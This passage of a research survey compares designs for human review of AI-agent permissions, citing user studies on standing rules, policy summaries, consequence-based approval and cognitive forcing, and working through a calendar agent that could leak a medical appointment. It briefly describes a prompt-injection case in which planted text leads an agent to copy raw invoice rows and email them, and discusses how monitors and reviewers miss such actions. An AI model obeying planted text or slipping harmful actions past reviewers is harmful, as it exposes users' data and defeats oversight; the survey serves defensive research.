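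When asked about an overreach action, people with standing rules approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% under per-action approval. These rates are not strictly comparable, because people with standing rules saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about. The rates for all overreach actions avoid this problem, and 60.4% ran under standing rules, compared with 40.3% under per-action approval. People who had just set rules may have felt they had already dealt with the risk, but this explanation was not testable in the study.

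Not every approval was a mistake, since a user who agrees to a call to the airport has arguably authorized it. All 31 people with standing rules who were asked about that call agreed to it. Without that action, the approval rates would still be 61% and 32%. Some people also approved actions similar to examples they had rejected. In 56 cases, a participant with standing rules answered "never" to an example before the task and was later asked about a similar real action. They approved the action in 24 of those cases.

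### Limits of the comparison

Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people for standing rules alone. These later recruits made up 19 of the final 35 people in the standing-rules group, and they could have differed from the others. But in the original random sample, the gap between standing rules and per-action approval was slightly larger than in the full sample, at 25.0 points (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2).

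Yan also assigned each action to a category before the study and checked the assignments by hand. The results therefore don't reflect labeling errors like those Yan's mapper makes, which would let some actions get past a "never" rule. The automatic reviewer's decisions were also fixed, and it had sent every overreach action to the participant. A reviewer that missed some of these actions would have done worse.

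The session took about 11 minutes and put no real money or data at risk. More than a third of the actions were overreach, which is probably far more than most users would see. The three designs also differed in several ways, so the study cannot isolate the effect of setting one's own rules.

The four categories were broad, and people may commit more readily to narrower rules. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) tested a program that offers broader and narrower permissions side by side. For example, when an agent asks to email a file, the user can limit which files it may attach and who may receive them. Sixteen people did some tasks with these options and others with the usual "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" buttons. They granted a standing permission in 46.3% of decisions with the program's options and 13.3% with the usual buttons.

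This shows that people are willing to use narrow permissions, but not that using them stops more harmful actions. The program's rule language also cannot express "never add external attendees to calendar events", because it cannot distinguish company addresses from outside ones.

Like Yan's participants, a generator can postpone decisions. Every prohibition that ends with "unless the user confirms" is an "ask" rule, so its protection depends on what the user later approves. Yan suggests that interfaces show typical actions that an "ask" rule would send back to the user and estimate how often this would happen. A generator could add that estimate to each "ask" rule in its draft.

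### Summaries of what a policy permits

Reviewers who read rules one at a time can misjudge their combined effect. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system that turns a request, such as one for access to July's calendar, into a formal permission that the user can edit. Two permissions can overlap, so removing one does not necessarily remove the access it grants.

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, address this kind of misreading with a tool that summarizes what a cloud policy allows. Software first builds a formal model of the policy and derives an exact pattern, E, that describes every resource the policy opens. This pattern can be unreadable, so a language model writes a shorter one, S. The software then counts the resource names that the two patterns cover, up to a fixed length:

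similarity = |S ∩ E| / |S ∪ E|

If the similarity is below a threshold set by the user, the tool shows the exact pattern instead. In one example, a pattern of more than 4,000 characters became a short one covering the songs in one folder and the lyrics in another. The check is necessary because a language model's summary can be badly wrong. The short pattern matched the exact one for 497 of 546 AWS policies, but had almost nothing in common with it for 27.

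Forty-one people from software and academic networks then reviewed policies, first from the raw code and then with the summaries:

| Task | Correct with raw code | Correct with summary |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy allows | 61% | 100% |
| Give an example of access that is too broad | 71% | 85% |
| Say what access an edit added | 44% | 95% |
| Say what access an edit removed | 39% | 93% |

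The improvement in giving an example could be due to chance, but the other three are statistically reliable. Everyone did the same tasks in the same order, so practice could explain part of the gains. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone could have raised the 39% to about 70%, which is still well below 93%. The edit in the last two tasks did not change who had access, so the right answer was "none" both times. The summaries cover only resources, not the actions or conditions in a policy.

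### Approval by consequence

An approval prompt usually shows only the next step, which can look harmless even when earlier steps have made it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Text planted by an attacker leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor, and nothing about the tool, recipient or file name looks wrong.

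Their interface shows the user's original restriction, the exact call, and a short statement of the combined effect. Here it states that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that statement. In a test, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four interfaces:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
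|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The inputs, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving reviewers the facts. After adjustment, organizing those facts by consequence reduced unsafe approvals by another 7.9 points, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so there may be no benefit. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the consequence statement.

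The design also needs the user to have stated the restriction. The software behind it detected 69 of 80 violations that had built up over several steps, but only 30 when the researchers removed the comparison with the user's restriction.

### Explanations and cognitive forcing

Adding an explanation to each generated rule may not help reviewers, because explanations can make people accept wrong answers more readily. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes five studies with 731 people, which found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Linking each prohibition to the hazard it prevents could make the listed rules easier to check, but reviewers would have no explanation to check for a rule that is missing.

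*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that participants in the emissions-data experiment mentioned earlier were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when this took extra work. A review screen that lets people approve with one click but requires a form to add a rule would discourage them from adding missing rules.

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept an automated suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only on request, after a 30-second wait, or after making their own choice. Together, these three designs significantly reduced reliance on wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs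 that helped most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

But *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

The study most relevant to specifications is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), in which 214 people reviewed whole AI-written plans, along with drafts, for five writing tasks. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked an essential step, and one had irrelevant steps. Before giving feedback, some people answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan's steps, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

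People who examined assumptions accepted faulty plans significantly less often than those who considered changes, but no kind of forcing was significantly better than none in the direct comparisons. In a model that adjusts for individual differences, examining assumptions appears to lower the odds of accurate feedback by more than half. That model also reverses the raw finding that people were less accurate on tasks with errors, so its accuracy variable may be coded backwards. Until someone resolves this, the study is weak evidence for or against forcing. Each kind of error also appeared in only one task, so the study cannot show whether forcing helps people notice a missing step.

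### Proposals without a test on reviewers

Yan's suggestion of showing typical actions could extend to a whole specification. The reviewer would see the rules alongside example calls that the policy allows, with every input filled in. This would help people who understand a general rule but fail to imagine what it covers.

The choice of examples matters. If one in 50 allowed emails would reveal something private, ten random examples would include at least one such email only about 18% of the time:

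1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

A generator should therefore look for the worst case. For each input that the policy leaves unrestricted, it could fill in the most sensitive data the agent's other tools can return. This could produce a harmful example even if nobody had anticipated the harm.

Xu recommends showing approvers the alternative minimal grants, but has tested the choice only on six language models. When the models were given only the permission names, all six agreed in just 39.8% of cases, so the grant offered by a generator that offers only one may depend on which model it uses.

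Planted errors measure whether a reviewer is paying attention. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies measure the share of planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers. It adds that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag. Anthropic's trial did this only for single actions. To test the review of a specification, someone could delete a necessary prohibition and see whether the reviewer asks for it. Hossain and colleagues propose a similar test with wrong or incomplete consequence statements.

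A few planted errors reveal little about one reviewer's ability. A reviewer who notices all five deleted rules could still have a true detection rate as low as about 55%. Finding a planted gap may also make a reviewer less inclined to look for a real one, so the tester should reveal that the gap was planted and ask the reviewer to look again.

In independent listing, reviewers write their own prohibitions before they see the generated ones, so that a tidy draft doesn't limit what they think about. The closest evidence comes from Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, in which one group chose before seeing the AI's suggestion. But those people picked from menus of about ten items, which is much easier than thinking of a danger unprompted.

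In the prescribing experiment, students missed 78% of the errors that the software had overlooked, but 49% when they worked without warnings. Listing first could therefore help, but even if it restored unaided performance, a reviewer would still miss about half the gaps. Two reviewers working separately would both miss about 24% (0.49²) if their mistakes were unrelated, though people with similar backgrounds would probably overlook many of the same gaps.

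### The calendar specification with one rule missing

The four-rule calendar specification from the previous section limits who may receive email, which events the agent may change, and how many messages it may send. It lacks a rule against revealing private details, so the agent can tell Bob about the user's medical appointment. The designs differ in how likely they are to expose this gap:

| Design | Status | What the reviewer would see or do | Would it expose the gap? |
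|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of permissions | Tested on cloud policies | "The agent may send any text to anyone attending the event" | Possibly, if "any text" brings private details to mind |
| Approval by consequence | Tested on single requests | "This email draws on your calendar" | Probably not |
| Questions about assumptions | Tested on writing plans, with unclear results | "What does the rule about recipients assume?" | Possibly |
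| Worst-case calls | Proposal | An email to Bob that mentions the appointment | Very likely |
| Alternative grants | Proposal | A standard calendar notice next to free-text email | Possibly |
| Planted errors | Proposal for specifications | A list with another rule deleted | No, but it could show that the reviewer misses such gaps |
| Independent listing | Proposal for specifications | A blank page | Perhaps half the time |

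Approval by consequence does poorly here for two reasons. The user never stated a restriction on private details, so the reviewer has nothing to compare the email with. The software also treats everything the agent has read as a possible source of what it writes. Because `list_events` returns the whole calendar, the software would attach the same statement to a harmless notification as to the leak to Bob.

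Asking the reviewer about assumptions might work better. The rule that limits email to attendees assumes that an attendee may read anything the agent writes, which is the specification's flaw. But the reviewer would have to recognize that assumption, and a generator that had missed the danger might not include the assumption among the possible answers.

Worst-case calls are the most promising because they show the reviewer what the missing rule would need to prevent. The policy places no limit on the `content` of an email, and `list_events` can return a medical appointment. A program can draft an email to Bob containing such an appointment from a test calendar and show it to the reviewer, who then only has to recognize that Bob should not receive it. This works only if the test calendar contains something sensitive and the program or its author knows which entries are sensitive.

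Independent listing should come before the other designs, because reviewers cannot forget the generated list once they have seen it. They could write down what they would not want the agent to do, compare their list with the draft, and then look at the worst-case calls. If either the comparison or the worst-case calls reveal the leak, the reviewer can add the missing rule: "The agent must not tell anyone about an event they are not attending unless the user confirms." The last four words make it an "ask" rule, so a user who never wants the agent to share such details would need to delete them.
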